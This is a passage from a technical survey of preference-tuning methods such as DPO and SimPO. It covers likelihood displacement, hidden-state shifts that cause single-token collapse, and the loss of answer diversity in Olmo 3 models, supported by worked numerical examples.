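Filtering by CHES score worked best in the refusal experiment. Razin and colleagues kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, and training on these with DPO raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but when they kept more, the rates fell again. Razin and colleagues leave open whether filtering helps in general instruction tuning. A filter this strict discards most of the data and may remove the comparisons from which the model learns fine distinctions.

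Another approach is to train on fresh samples from the policy. These are usually more probable under the policy than answers written by another model, so lowering the probability of one causes less squeezing. Yan and colleagues tested this with two Baichuan2 models on the mathematics problems. The comparison data contained either pairs of answers from the 33-billion-parameter model or reference solutions paired with wrong answers from another company's model.

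| Model | Before DPO | Baichuan2's own answers | Answers from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| 33 billion parameters | 25.7% | 29.9% | 28.6% |

The figures show the share of solutions that are fully correct. The large gap for the smaller model is less direct evidence than it seems, because that model did not write the answers it trained on. However, the two models assign those answers broadly similar relative probabilities. The sources also differ in style and difficulty, so squeezing may not explain the whole gap.

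Fresh samples are not sufficient either. In the refusal experiment, each model had written its own answers, but refusal rates still fell sharply because most pairs contained two similar answers.

### Sharpness-aware training

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, change the optimiser instead of the loss or the data. Sharpness-aware minimisation first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. It normally favours solutions where small changes to the weights barely change the loss.

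Luo and colleagues show that squeezing grows fastest in the directions where the loss curves most. The sharpness-aware gradient adds a correction for curvature. When training pushes an answer down, a negative correction counteracts squeezing and a positive one worsens it. In the four-token example, the step against the fourth token leaves the other three at 0.68, 0.25 and 0.06. With a negative correction of strength 1, they end at 0.65, 0.28 and 0.07, so the most likely token still gains probability, but less than it would without the correction.

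The full method nearly doubles the computation needed for training because it computes every gradient twice. Luo and colleagues therefore perturb only the output layer, which adds almost no computation. In experiments with GPT-2 and the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the sharpness-aware method raised the probability of the chosen answers, slowed the fall in the probability of the rejected ones and kept the answers the model already rated most likely from gaining probability. They also report consistent benchmark gains over DPO with Pythia, Mistral 7B and Gemma-2B-IT. However, the theory assumes that the hidden states stay fixed, so it does not cover the movement from No towards Yes, which comes from changes in those states.

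### When a fall does no harm

Some displacement is harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer Yes over No, the probability of Yes fell from 0.99 to 0.03, the largest drop in the table, but much of the lost probability went to "yes" and other spellings of the same answer. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has made many models better at following instructions, which suggests that displacement is often harmless in that kind of training.

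The probability of preferred answers can fall even in the setting that gives the best results. Yan and colleagues measured the average log-probability per token of the chosen answers before and after DPO. For the smaller Baichuan2 model, it fell from −0.918 to −0.968 when training used only answers from the Baichuan2 family. It rose in all three settings that included answers from other sources, but the model solved fewer problems after training in each of them.

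An ideal policy can also meet the definition of displacement. Suppose three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the reference model finds them equally likely, and raters compare every pair and always choose the better answer. The best answer is then chosen twice and the middle one once. At β = 0.1, the RLHF optimum gives the best answer a probability of 99.995%. Its log-probability rises by 1.1 nats, and the middle answer's falls by 8.9 nats. Averaged over the three comparisons, the log-probability of the chosen answer falls by 2.2 nats. The middle answer should lose probability to the best one, even though it is better than the worst.

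## What happens to the hidden states

In the example with No, Never and Yes, each DPO step moved a hidden state in a direction that favoured Yes, a token outside the comparison. Researchers claim that preference tuning narrows a model's hidden states, meaning they vary along fewer directions, and that it moves them all by nearly the same vector. For DPO, the evidence for narrowing is weak, and some of it suggests the opposite. The evidence for a shared shift is stronger, although the worst damage appears under losses that push harder than ordinary DPO.

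### Effective rank and anisotropy

Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalue shares. With eigenvalues of 3 and 1, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, their entropy is 0.56 nats, and the effective rank is 1.75. If training raises the first eigenvalue to 9, the effective rank falls to 1.38, even though the hidden states vary as much as before along the second direction. Effective rank can therefore fall because variance has grown in one direction, even if it has not shrunk in any other.

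In their study of sequential post-training, Liu and colleagues also report the participation ratio, which is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. In this example it falls from 1.6 to 1.22. The participation ratio depends mostly on the largest eigenvalues, whereas effective rank is more sensitive to the many small ones.

Anisotropy is an uneven spread of vectors across directions. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) use the term in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* when a few eigenvalues dominate. Liu and colleagues measure anisotropy by the average cosine similarity between pairs of hidden states. The two measures can disagree because adding the same vector to every hidden state affects the raw cosine similarity but not the eigenvalues.

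A lower effective rank is not always a sign of damage. Li, Agrawal and colleagues tracked OLMo and Pythia models through pretraining. The effective rank first fell sharply, and at that stage the models wrote repetitive text that ignored the context. The rank then grew two- to threefold and later fell again. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, came during this second fall.

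The directions with the most variation are also not the most important for a model's accuracy. Removing the top ten from the hidden states of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model lowered its accuracy on SciQ, a set of four-option science questions, only from 97.0% to 96.6%. Keeping only those ten lowered it to 15.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

### Effective rank rose during DPO

The most direct evidence on DPO comes from Tülu 3.1 8B, a version of Llama 3.1 that the Allen Institute for AI trained with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Li, Agrawal and colleagues reproduced the first two stages to get intermediate checkpoints and measured the effective rank of the last layer's hidden states, taken at the final token of each text. The effective rank rose steadily during SFT and DPO and fell steadily during RLVR.

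To explain the rise, they point out that DPO has the same form as a contrastive loss, which vision researchers use to train a network to pick a matching image out of a set. In DPO, the set contains only one wrong option. In vision, such training tends to raise the effective rank because the network learns more features that distinguish the options. It is plausible that DPO raises the rank for the same reason, but the experiment shows only that the rank went up.

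After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model was more likely than the DPO model to solve a mathematics competition problem within 16 attempts, but less likely to solve it within 256. This fits the idea that narrower hidden states go with less varied answers. However, Li, Agrawal and colleagues call their findings primarily correlational, and the post-training result comes from one model family and one recipe. They also associate the higher rank after SFT and DPO with poorer performance on unfamiliar data, but they tested this only with SFT.

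Liu and colleagues seem at first to have found the opposite. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in stages and ran the same 12,000 texts through every checkpoint. The effective rank, as a fraction of the number of dimensions, fell from 0.74 to 0.71 after general instruction tuning, then to 0.66 after mathematics, 0.63 after code and 0.58 after safety training. The model's score after a short, fixed amount of training on a new task also fell, from 71.0 to 60.7.

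But all four stages were supervised, so the figures don't measure the effect of preference tuning. DPO appears only as the last stage of a different sequence. Liu and colleagues report that it increases anisotropy, which they attribute to its direct effect on the margins. If they measured anisotropy with raw cosine similarity, a shared shift in the hidden states would be enough to produce the increase, so the result doesn't contradict the rise in Tülu.

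It is also uncertain whether lower rank impairs later learning. Rank and score both fell at every stage, but any measure that declines with more training would show the same pattern. A short return to general instructions raised the rank to 0.64 and the score to 65.2. This is better evidence of a link, but practice on general instructions may help with new tasks directly rather than by raising the rank.

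### Weight vectors that point the same way

A third claim about narrowing concerns the model's weights. Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025) argue in *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* that DPO makes the columns of a weight matrix, which they call "neurons", point in similar directions. They blame this for long-winded, repetitive answers and forgotten knowledge.

Their measure, hyperspherical energy, is the sum of 1/distance over all ordered pairs of columns, after each column is scaled to length 1. Two columns at right angles are 1.41 apart and have an energy of 1.41. At an angle of 10 degrees, they are 0.17 apart and have an energy of 11.5. In the layers examined, SFT lowered the energy and DPO raised it, with a larger rise when β was smaller.

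These measurements cover the query and value matrices used for attention in the first two layers, not hidden states. The pattern with β is also weak evidence that crowding causes the bad answers, because a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model in every respect.

Yang and colleagues then tested a remedy, RoPO, which rotates all the columns of a matrix together and rescales each one. This preserves the angles between columns, so the energy cannot change. With Mistral 7B, RoPO's length-weighted win rate against GPT-4 on the chat benchmark MT-Bench was 24.0%, compared with 14.8% for DPO. With Llama 3 8B, RoPO kept an average accuracy of 85.4% on eight commonsense benchmarks, compared with 83.8% for DPO.

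However, RoPO trains only 0.015% of the parameters, and that alone could limit forgetting. When Yang and colleagues ran DPO with small adapters that do not preserve the angles, accuracy on the commonsense benchmarks was 85.0%, the same as before preference tuning. The win rates are stronger evidence for preserving angles, because a similar method without the rotation had lower win rates than RoPO.

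Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, examined weights more broadly, across 29 training steps in 12 sequences that included SFT, DPO and several kinds of reinforcement learning. They compared the singular values of each weight matrix before and after training. These values give the strength of the matrix's separate input-to-output routes. The two lists had a cosine similarity above 0.9999 at every step. If the columns had crowded together on a large scale, a few routes would have become dominant and the similarity would have dropped.

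Cosine similarity is not very sensitive to changes in small singular values, though. If a matrix had singular values of 10 and 1, and the smaller one shrank by a tenth, the cosine similarity would still be 0.99995. These results therefore rule out a wholesale collapse of the weights but not a modest rise in hyperspherical energy.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found evidence consistent with this in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, which tracked the internal activity that accompanies repetition and sycophancy. SFT substantially moved the directions along which this activity varied, while training on rewards mostly left them in place and changed how often, or how strongly, the model used them.

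### Small offsets that change behaviour

Preference tuning can change behaviour by moving hidden states, without narrowing them. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 less toxic. The vectors that produce toxic text were still in the model, but DPO had learned an offset that moved the hidden states out of the regions that activate them. When the researchers enlarged those regions by making seven of the vectors that define them ten times larger, the toxicity returned.

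The one-token comparisons suggest that such an offset arises because DPO moves the hidden state along the difference between the two tokens' output vectors, which is the same for every prompt. *MetaSteer* (2026) concludes that DPO's effect on the hidden state is approximately a shift along one fixed direction. For longer answers, the derivation applies exactly only at the first position where the two answers differ.

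A shift in this direction increases the margin, which lowers the loss. The shift that can break a model is a different one, which hardly affects the margin.

### High ranking accuracy, broken text

In their *ECHO* study, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 5,383 lists of four responses to driving situations, ranked by how severe the physical consequences would be. They used the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to lists. The probability of picking the best answer is

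exp(β × score(best)) / (sum of exp(β × score) over the list)

The loss applies the same formula to the remaining three answers and then to the last two. An answer's score is its average log-probability per token, computed without a reference model. With two answers per list, the loss is SimPO without the target margin.

On 600 unseen lists, the tuned model scored the best answer highest 99.5% of the time. When it wrote its own answers, 96% of its samples were broken, and most repeated "textt", a token that the original model almost never produced. After 504 training steps, this token had absorbed 89% of the probability that other tokens lost relative to the original model. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues use the term "vocabulary well" for a token that absorbs most of this released probability.

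When the training was repeated on 17 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 14 collapsed. Six did so within the original number of steps, three at three times that number and five at six times. Twelve formed a single-token well. In the other two, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B, most samples cycled through forms of "collision" or "crash". Of the three models that did not meet the criterion for collapse, two had been trained for at most three times the original number of steps, and one of those already repeated "speed" in 39% of its samples.

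The count includes models whose text was still mostly intact. The smallest Qwen2.5 model had put 94% of its released probability on one token, but only 8% of its samples were broken. A well can go unnoticed if it takes over only after the answer would normally end.

Training all the weights instead of small adapters gave the same outcome. The researchers used two earlier runs to predict that a third would collapse between steps 200 and 300, and it collapsed at step 250.

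### Splitting the change into two parts

To find the cause, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues compared the last hidden state at each position t before and after training, on the same text. They split the change into two parts:

h(t) − h_base(t) = b + r(t)

The shared shift b is the average change over all positions in a set of rejected answers, and the residual r(t) is the change at position t minus b. If the changes at two positions are (10, 1) and (10, −1), then b is (10, 0) and the residuals are (0, 1) and (0, −1).

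In trained models, the shift was shared across answers. When it was calculated separately for each of 900 rejected answers, the median cosine similarity with the overall average was above 0.97 in all six runs measured. The similarity between the shifts for chosen and rejected answers ranged from 0.83 to 0.996.

An example shows why such a shift barely affects the loss. Suppose the tokens of the chosen answer have an average log-probability of −0.2 nats and those of the rejected answer −0.7. A rare token Z has a log-probability of −20 at every position. Training then adds the same vector b to every hidden state, which raises Z's logit by 40 and leaves the other logits unchanged. Z now has nearly all the probability, and the log-probability of every other token falls by 20 nats. The averages are now −20.2 and −20.7, but the difference is still 0.5.

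The cancellation is exact only if Z is equally unlikely everywhere. If its log-probability is −19 in the rejected answer, the tokens of that answer lose 21 nats instead of 20, and the difference grows by 1. The loss then changes slightly, but far less than one would expect from the damage.

The researchers measured both effects by adding the trained shift to the original models. In the four collapsed runs they tested, the shift lowered the scores of chosen and rejected answers by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the margin by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats. The cosine similarity between b and the direction that would increase the margin fastest, roughly the one *MetaSteer* describes, was at most 0.16.

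The loss is insensitive to the shift, which explains why nothing stops it, but not what makes it grow or why it points at a rare token. Random vectors of the same length lowered the scores in these runs by only about 0.3 to 2 nats, so the shift's direction is not accidental. Llama-2-7B also developed a large shared shift, of length 56, when trained only to imitate the chosen driving responses. That shift raised no token's logit by more than 3.4, and no well formed. Fine-tuning in general seems to produce a shared shift, while the ranking loss determines where it points.

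### Testing the cause

Four interventions connect the shift to the collapse. In the first, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues added the shift b and the residual r(t) separately to the original hidden states. The shift alone made the well token the most likely one at nearly every position in the rejected answers. The residual alone rarely did, and in the full model it partly counteracted the shift.

They also changed the training by subtracting the current shift from the hidden states before calculating the scores of rejected answers, a step they call centring. The chosen scores still included the shift, so pointing it at a rare token now lowered only those scores and reduced the margin, whereas before the effects had cancelled out. The trained model kept a shift of nearly the same length, but the shift no longer pointed at a particular token, and no well appeared.

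In the third test, the researchers added the shift, b, to an untrained copy of the model. The well token then dominated the output for every test prompt, which did not happen with random vectors of the same length. When the researchers removed the part of b in the direction of the well token, the model collapsed onto a different token.

The last test subtracted half of the shift's effect from the collapsed model's logits. The share of broken answers to 60 prompts fell from 100% to 0%. Suppressing only the well token's logit left 22% broken, because another rare token took its place. The repaired model wrote normal text again but did not use the answer format of the driving data, so removing the shift undid the damage without making the training successful.

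Together, these tests are strong evidence that the shift causes the single-token wells. They also count against the simpler explanation that the logits had grown too large overall. A penalty that cut the overall scale of the logits by a factor of 2.5 still left 65% to 66% of the released probability in the well.

### When one token takes over

At each position, the original model's top token has a logit m nats higher than the future well token's. This difference is called the base gap. The shift raises the well token's logit relative to the original top token's by a gain g. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues call g/m the dose. If only these two tokens matter and the residual is zero, the well token overtakes the original top token when the dose exceeds 1.

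The takeover can be sudden because the softmax is exponential. With a base gap of 20 nats, a gain of 10 leaves the well token with a probability of 0.005%. A gain of 18 raises it to 12%, and a gain of 22 raises it to 88%.

For the shift alone, this threshold follows from arithmetic. In trained models, the residual can help or hinder, so whether the threshold holds has to be tested. In 510 snapshots taken during training, the well token was never the most likely token at a majority of positions while the median dose was below 1. Once it started to spread, it usually went from under 10% of positions to a majority within 100 to 300 steps.

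A dose above 1 is not enough to cause collapse. In Llama-3.2-3B, the median dose for the common token "e" reached 2.75, but "e" became the most likely token at only 29% of positions and the text stayed fluent. This model's rejected answers had lost more than 30 nats of log-probability per token, so a large displacement does not always cause collapse either.

Many wells are rare tokens with unusually long output vectors. When the hidden state shifts in roughly the direction of these vectors, their logits rise more, because the change in a logit is proportional to the length of the token's vector. The original models typically placed these tokens 17 to 39 nats below the most likely token, so squeezing, which favours tokens that are already likely, doesn't explain them. Ordinary tokens can also be wells. On UltraFeedback, for example, Llama-2-7B collapsed onto "Conf".

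### How far each loss pushes

These losses push the two scores apart at every margin, but at a margin of 5 the gradient weight σ(−margin) is about 1% of its value at zero. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues treat 5 as the stopping point and convert it into a difference in log-probability per token, which they call the loss's demand.

- Their per-token ranking loss multiplies the difference between the averages by β = 0.12, so it demands 5/0.12, or about 42 nats per token.
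- SimPO with β = 2.5 also has to overcome its target margin of 1, so it demands (5 + 1)/2.5, or 2.4 nats.
- DPO with β = 0.1 adds up log-probabilities over the whole answer. With an average of 182 tokens, it demands 5/(0.1 × 182), or about 0.3 nats.

By the same formula, the Olmo developers' length-normalised DPO, with β = 5, requires 1 nat per token. For ordinary DPO, the requirement depends on answer length. With 20-token answers it would be 2.5 nats per token, about the same as for SimPO.

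The table shows results on UltraFeedback pairs. The base budget is three passes over the data. The win rate is the share of 300 new prompts for which a public reward model scored the tuned model's answer higher than the original model's.

| Loss and starting point | Budget | Demand (nats) | Length of shift | Median dose | Broken or repetitive | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, Llama-2-7B | 1× | 42 | 84 | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
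| Same, with a reference model | 3× | 42 | 91 | 4.53 | 99% | 17% |
| SimPO, Llama-2-7B | 1× | 2.4 | 114 | 0.29 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, all weights trained | 3× | 2.4 | 85 | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
| SimPO, Llama-3-8B after SFT | 1× | 3.0 | 33 | 0.15 | 1.3% | 63% |
| SimPO, Llama-3-8B after SFT | 3× | 3.0 | 77 | 0.19 | 0% | 34% |
| DPO, Llama-2-7B | 1× | 0.3 | 14 | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, Llama-2-7B | 3× | 0.3 | 44 | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

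Adding a reference model to the per-token loss did not protect against collapse. The length of the hidden-state shift does not reliably indicate collapse. SimPO's shift at the base budget was longer than the collapsed model's, but it did not point towards any single token.

A small demand cannot fully explain why DPO is safe from wells, although Li, Javanmardi and colleagues give it as the reason. When they ran DPO with much smaller values of β, down to 0.0003, at which the formula gives a demand of about 92 nats, the dose stayed below 1 in every run. Conversely, SimPO's demand is only 2.4 nats, far less than the median base gap of 17.5 nats, yet SimPO passed the threshold after longer training of all the weights.

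Answer length may also be a factor, though the experiments do not isolate it. Suppose a shift lowers every token's log-probability by 1 nat, and the chosen answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one 150. Both per-token averages fall by 1, so a loss based on the difference between them stays the same. The sums fall by 200 and 150, which lowers the DPO margin by 50β, or 5 at β = 0.1. If chosen answers tend to be longer, DPO therefore penalises such a shift, whereas a loss based on averages does not.

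SimPO's low win rate at the base budget reflects diffuse degradation into strings of unrelated words. Adding SimPO's shared shift to the original model did not reproduce such text, so the shift does not explain it. Starting from an SFT model, as developers normally do, gave much better results at the base budget. Three times as much training from that start did not produce a well either, but the win rate fell from 63% to 34% while accuracy on unseen pairs rose from 67% to 75%.

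The same conflict appears across 17 runs with Llama-2-7B. The better a model ranked unseen answers, the less often two public reward models preferred the answers it generated, with rank correlations of −0.78 and −0.79. The runs used different losses, so part of the correlation reflects those differences rather than the effect of longer training with any one loss.

### Limiting the shift

The simplest way to avoid a well is to use a loss with a low demand, but models trained with some stronger losses learn things that models trained on pairs do not. On the driving data, models trained on lists of four also ranked unseen rejected answers correctly 82% to 92% of the time, compared with 17% to 27% for models trained on pairs.

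To make such losses safer, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues combined centring with a penalty on the length of b, a penalty on its "loudness", or both. Loudness is a smooth version of the largest increase that b causes in any token's logit. They also kept an SFT term on the chosen answer. They tested this on four base models, giving each at least as much training as had made it collapse. At most about 12% of samples were broken, and pairwise accuracy was between 94% and 96%.

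Methods that protect only the probability of the chosen answer did not prevent wells. On Llama-2-7B, 71% to 81% of the released probability still went to one rare token with either the SFT term alone or DPO-Positive. But with the SFT term alone, the model rarely reached the well while answering, and only 2% of the samples were broken, fewer than with the loudness penalty.

The SFT term also seems to matter more for answer quality. Controlling the shift prevents one kind of failure but does not by itself produce good answers. On UltraFeedback, the combined method won 65% of comparisons with the original model, the SFT term alone won 64%, and centring plus the loudness penalty alone won only 17%.

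The protection also weakened with more training. At six times the base budget, some probability in both OLMo models moved to punctuation and early endings, and where a well survived, the residual raised it. A further penalty on the residual fixed this in OLMo 3, but in OLMo 2 the probability moved to families of related words and rare tokens.

Most of the runs used a single random seed. The two main settings had two more seeds, and all of those runs collapsed onto the same tokens as before. The 14 collapses out of 17 come from the driving data and the loss with the highest demand, so this rate is not an estimate of how often DPO fails in practice. Almost all the comparisons between losses also start from base models, whereas developers usually begin preference tuning after SFT. The researchers estimate that SFT would delay a well rather than prevent it, because it enlarged the base gaps of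 three candidate tokens by at most 22%.

### Why effective rank misses a shared shift

Li, Agrawal and colleagues found that effective rank rose during Tülu's DPO stage. The hidden states could also have undergone a growing shared shift during that stage, because adding the same vector to every hidden state leaves the effective rank unchanged. The collapse of Llama-2-7B onto "textt" does not show that its hidden states had become less varied.

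Real shifts vary between contexts, and this variation does affect the effective rank. Suppose hidden states vary equally along two directions, with eigenvalues of 1 and 1, so the effective rank is 2. Adding 10 along the first direction in every context leaves it at 2. Adding 9 in half of the contexts and 11 in the other half, independently of the original variation, raises the first eigenvalue to 2 and lowers the effective rank to 1.89. The effective rank therefore reflects the difference of 2 between contexts but not the average shift of 10. Detecting the average shift requires comparing the mean hidden state with that of the reference model on the same texts. Multiplying the difference by the output vectors then shows which tokens it favours.

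## Loss of variety in the answers

Researchers test whether tuning has made a model's answers more alike by sampling several answers to the same prompt and measuring how much they differ. In the Olmo 3 models, SFT followed by DPO and RLVR removed about two thirds of the variety in meaning, and SFT accounted for more of the loss than DPO.

### Three measures of variety

Distinct n-grams measure variety in wording. An n-gram is a run of n words or tokens, and the score is the number of different n-grams in a set of answers divided by the total number. "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" contain eight words, five of them different, so the score for single words is 5/8, or 0.63. They contain six pairs of neighbouring words, four of them different, so the score for pairs is 0.67. Longer answers tend to score lower because they reuse common words. Karouzos and colleagues therefore divide the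 number of different n-grams by the number expected from random draws out of the vocabulary. This correction is small when the vocabulary is large, because 5,000 random draws from 100,000 tokens would give about 4,900 different ones.

Mean embedding distance measures variety in meaning. A separate model turns each answer into a vector, called an embedding, and gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The distance between two answers is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors, and the measure averages this over all pairs. If two of three answers are paraphrases with a similarity of 0.9, and the third has a similarity of 0.3 to each, the distances are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7, and their mean is 0.5.

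The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. One writes the similarities as a matrix with ones on the diagonal, divides it by the number of answers, and computes its eigenvalues λ:

Vendi score = exp(−sum of λ ln λ)

The Vendi score uses the formula for effective rank, applied to a handful of answers instead of a large set of hidden states. In the example, the eigenvalues are 0.69, 0.28 and 0.03, and the score is 2.07, close to the two distinct answers a reader would count. Three identical answers would score 1, and three answers with zero similarity to each other would score 3. The Vendi score and the mean distance use the same embeddings, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

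### Three lines of Olmo 3

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) compared SFT and RLHF in an early controlled study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They found that RLHF reduced variety both among the answers to one prompt and across answers to different prompts.

Karouzos and colleagues followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through every stage of training after the base model. The models form three lines:

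- The Think line learns from reasoning examples by two teacher models, then goes through DPO and RLVR.
- The Instruct line continues from the Think line's SFT model. It gets a second round of SFT on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without reasoning traces, and then its own DPO and RLVR.
- The RL-Zero line skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

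They sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and questions on which people's values differ. They removed the reasoning traces and compared only the final answers. The table gives the average change in mean embedding distance, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
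| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

DPO removed about a tenth of the variety that remained in the Think line and more than a third of what remained in the Instruct line. The Think line had less variety left to remove, but that does not fully explain the difference in these proportions. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that once a model has collapsed, the chosen and rejected answers are both close to what it would write, so the gradients are small. This explanation fits poorly with the Olmo 3 pairs, many of which came from two Qwen3 models and did not become more alike when the policy's own answers did. The Instruct line's DPO data also differed, adding multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the data from that of the starting point.

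The effect also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In the Instruct line, DPO removed 63% of the base model's variety on a test of predicting code output and 53% on news summaries, but only 2% on WildBench, a collection of real user requests. It increased variety by 21% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

SFT does not always reduce variety either. The Instruct line started from a model with only 38% of the base variety, and its own SFT stage raised this to 62%. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that SFT has no built-in bias towards collapse and can raise or lower a model's variety towards that of its training data. The steep loss in the Think line therefore probably reflects how similarly its two teachers write, though Karouzos and colleagues did not test this by varying the number of teachers.

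The RL-Zero models' answers are varied but worse than those of the final Think and Instruct models. The RL-Zero models solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. In story writing, they did no better than the base model, whereas a judge model preferred the Think and Instruct stories to the base model's 97% of the time. The judge compares stories one pair at a time, however, so its preferences would not show whether every story had the same plot.

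### New words for the same content

Averaged over the tasks, the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, so 16 answers from a final Think or Instruct model contained fewer than two effectively different ones. Variety in wording fell much less and often increased. On story prompts, the Think line's n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Some of the rise in the n-gram score may come from less repetition within single answers, since such repetition also lowers the score and base models are prone to it in long texts.

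Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier to measure how much answers contradict one another. The score is near 0 when answers imply each other, 1 when they are unrelated and above 1 when contradictions outweigh agreement. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, the base model scored 1.09, the final Think model 1.04 and the final Instruct model 0.95. The Think model's answers had become similar in embedding distance but still contradicted each other. They may represent several points of view or may simply be inconsistent, and the score does not distinguish between these possibilities.

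### Fewer mistakes or fewer solutions

A model's answers can become less varied because it makes fewer mistakes or because it gives fewer different correct solutions. To separate these effects, Karouzos and colleagues calculated the mean embedding distance twice for six tasks with checkable answers, once over all 16 answers and once over only the correct ones. The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model, and its last column divides the fall in distance among correct answers by the fall among all answers.

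| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | Share of the loss that persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% |
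| Programs (HumanEval) | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues give lower shares in their own summary: 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval. In both versions, IFEval has the highest share and HumanEval the lowest. The HumanEval figure is the least certain because the base model rarely solved these problems, so its variety among correct answers comes from a small and probably easier subset.

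On HumanEval, most of the lost variety consisted of broken programs, so little of the loss is a defect. On IFEval, nearly all of it consisted of acceptable answers. Even that loss doesn't harm someone who needs only one correct solution, but it does harm people who sample repeatedly. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy by 24 percentage points but the final Think model's by only 0.4, although the Think model was already so accurate that it had little to gain.

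The drawback is clearer on HumanEval, where the final Think model solved more problems than the Instruct model with one attempt (87.7% against 81.2%) but fewer with 16 (95.7% against 98.2%). If a model's most likely answer is wrong, further samples mostly repeat the error. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions, majority voting lowered the Think model's accuracy from 8.6% to 6.9%.

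This method can't be used for prompts that ask for stories or political opinions, since nobody can mark the answers as correct. For these prompts, a fall in variety has to be judged against what users want.

### Raters who like familiar text

The RLHF objective amplifies whatever most raters prefer, but the raters may also have a taste that reduces variety. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people favour text that is familiar and easy to process, which they call typicality bias. They write the reward as

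r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

where r_true is the answer's real quality and α is the weight raters give to typicality. The base model's log-probability serves as a measure of how typical the answer is. Inserting this reward into the RLHF optimum gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

Typicality bias favours the more common of two equally good answers, so tuning increases the ratio between their probabilities. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the ratio under the reference model is raised to the power 6.7, so a joke that was twice as likely as an equally good one becomes about 100 times as likely. Collecting more comparisons would not help, because a reward model that fits the raters perfectly also reproduces their bias.

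To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used 6,874 pairs of answers from the HelpSteer dataset in which both answers had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to give a higher helpfulness rating to the answer that was more likely under a base model. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

Raters do seem to prefer likely text, but it is unclear whether this preference is strong enough to cause collapse. *Verbalized Sampling* describes the fit as using log-likelihood per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If ratings depend on the average per token, then for answers of 50 tokens the effective α is 0.57/50, the exponent is only 1.1, and the more common joke becomes 2.2 times as likely instead of 100 times. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. A clearer answer may be both more probable and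 more helpful, and the fit would count raters' preference for it as bias.

The Olmo 3 results limit how much the theory can explain. Most of the Think line's loss of variety came during SFT, which involves no preferences. The DPO stages relied largely on a GPT judge and differences in model size, so human taste could have influenced them only through models that had learned it earlier.

### Different models, similar answers

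Switching between models may restore little variety, because different models often give similar answers to the same prompt. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a prompt had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average similarity was 0.71 to 0.82. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case, and two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

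Jiang and colleagues compared finished models with each other, not with their base models, so the study does not show that preference tuning made the models similar. They mention shared data sources and training on other models' output as possible causes.

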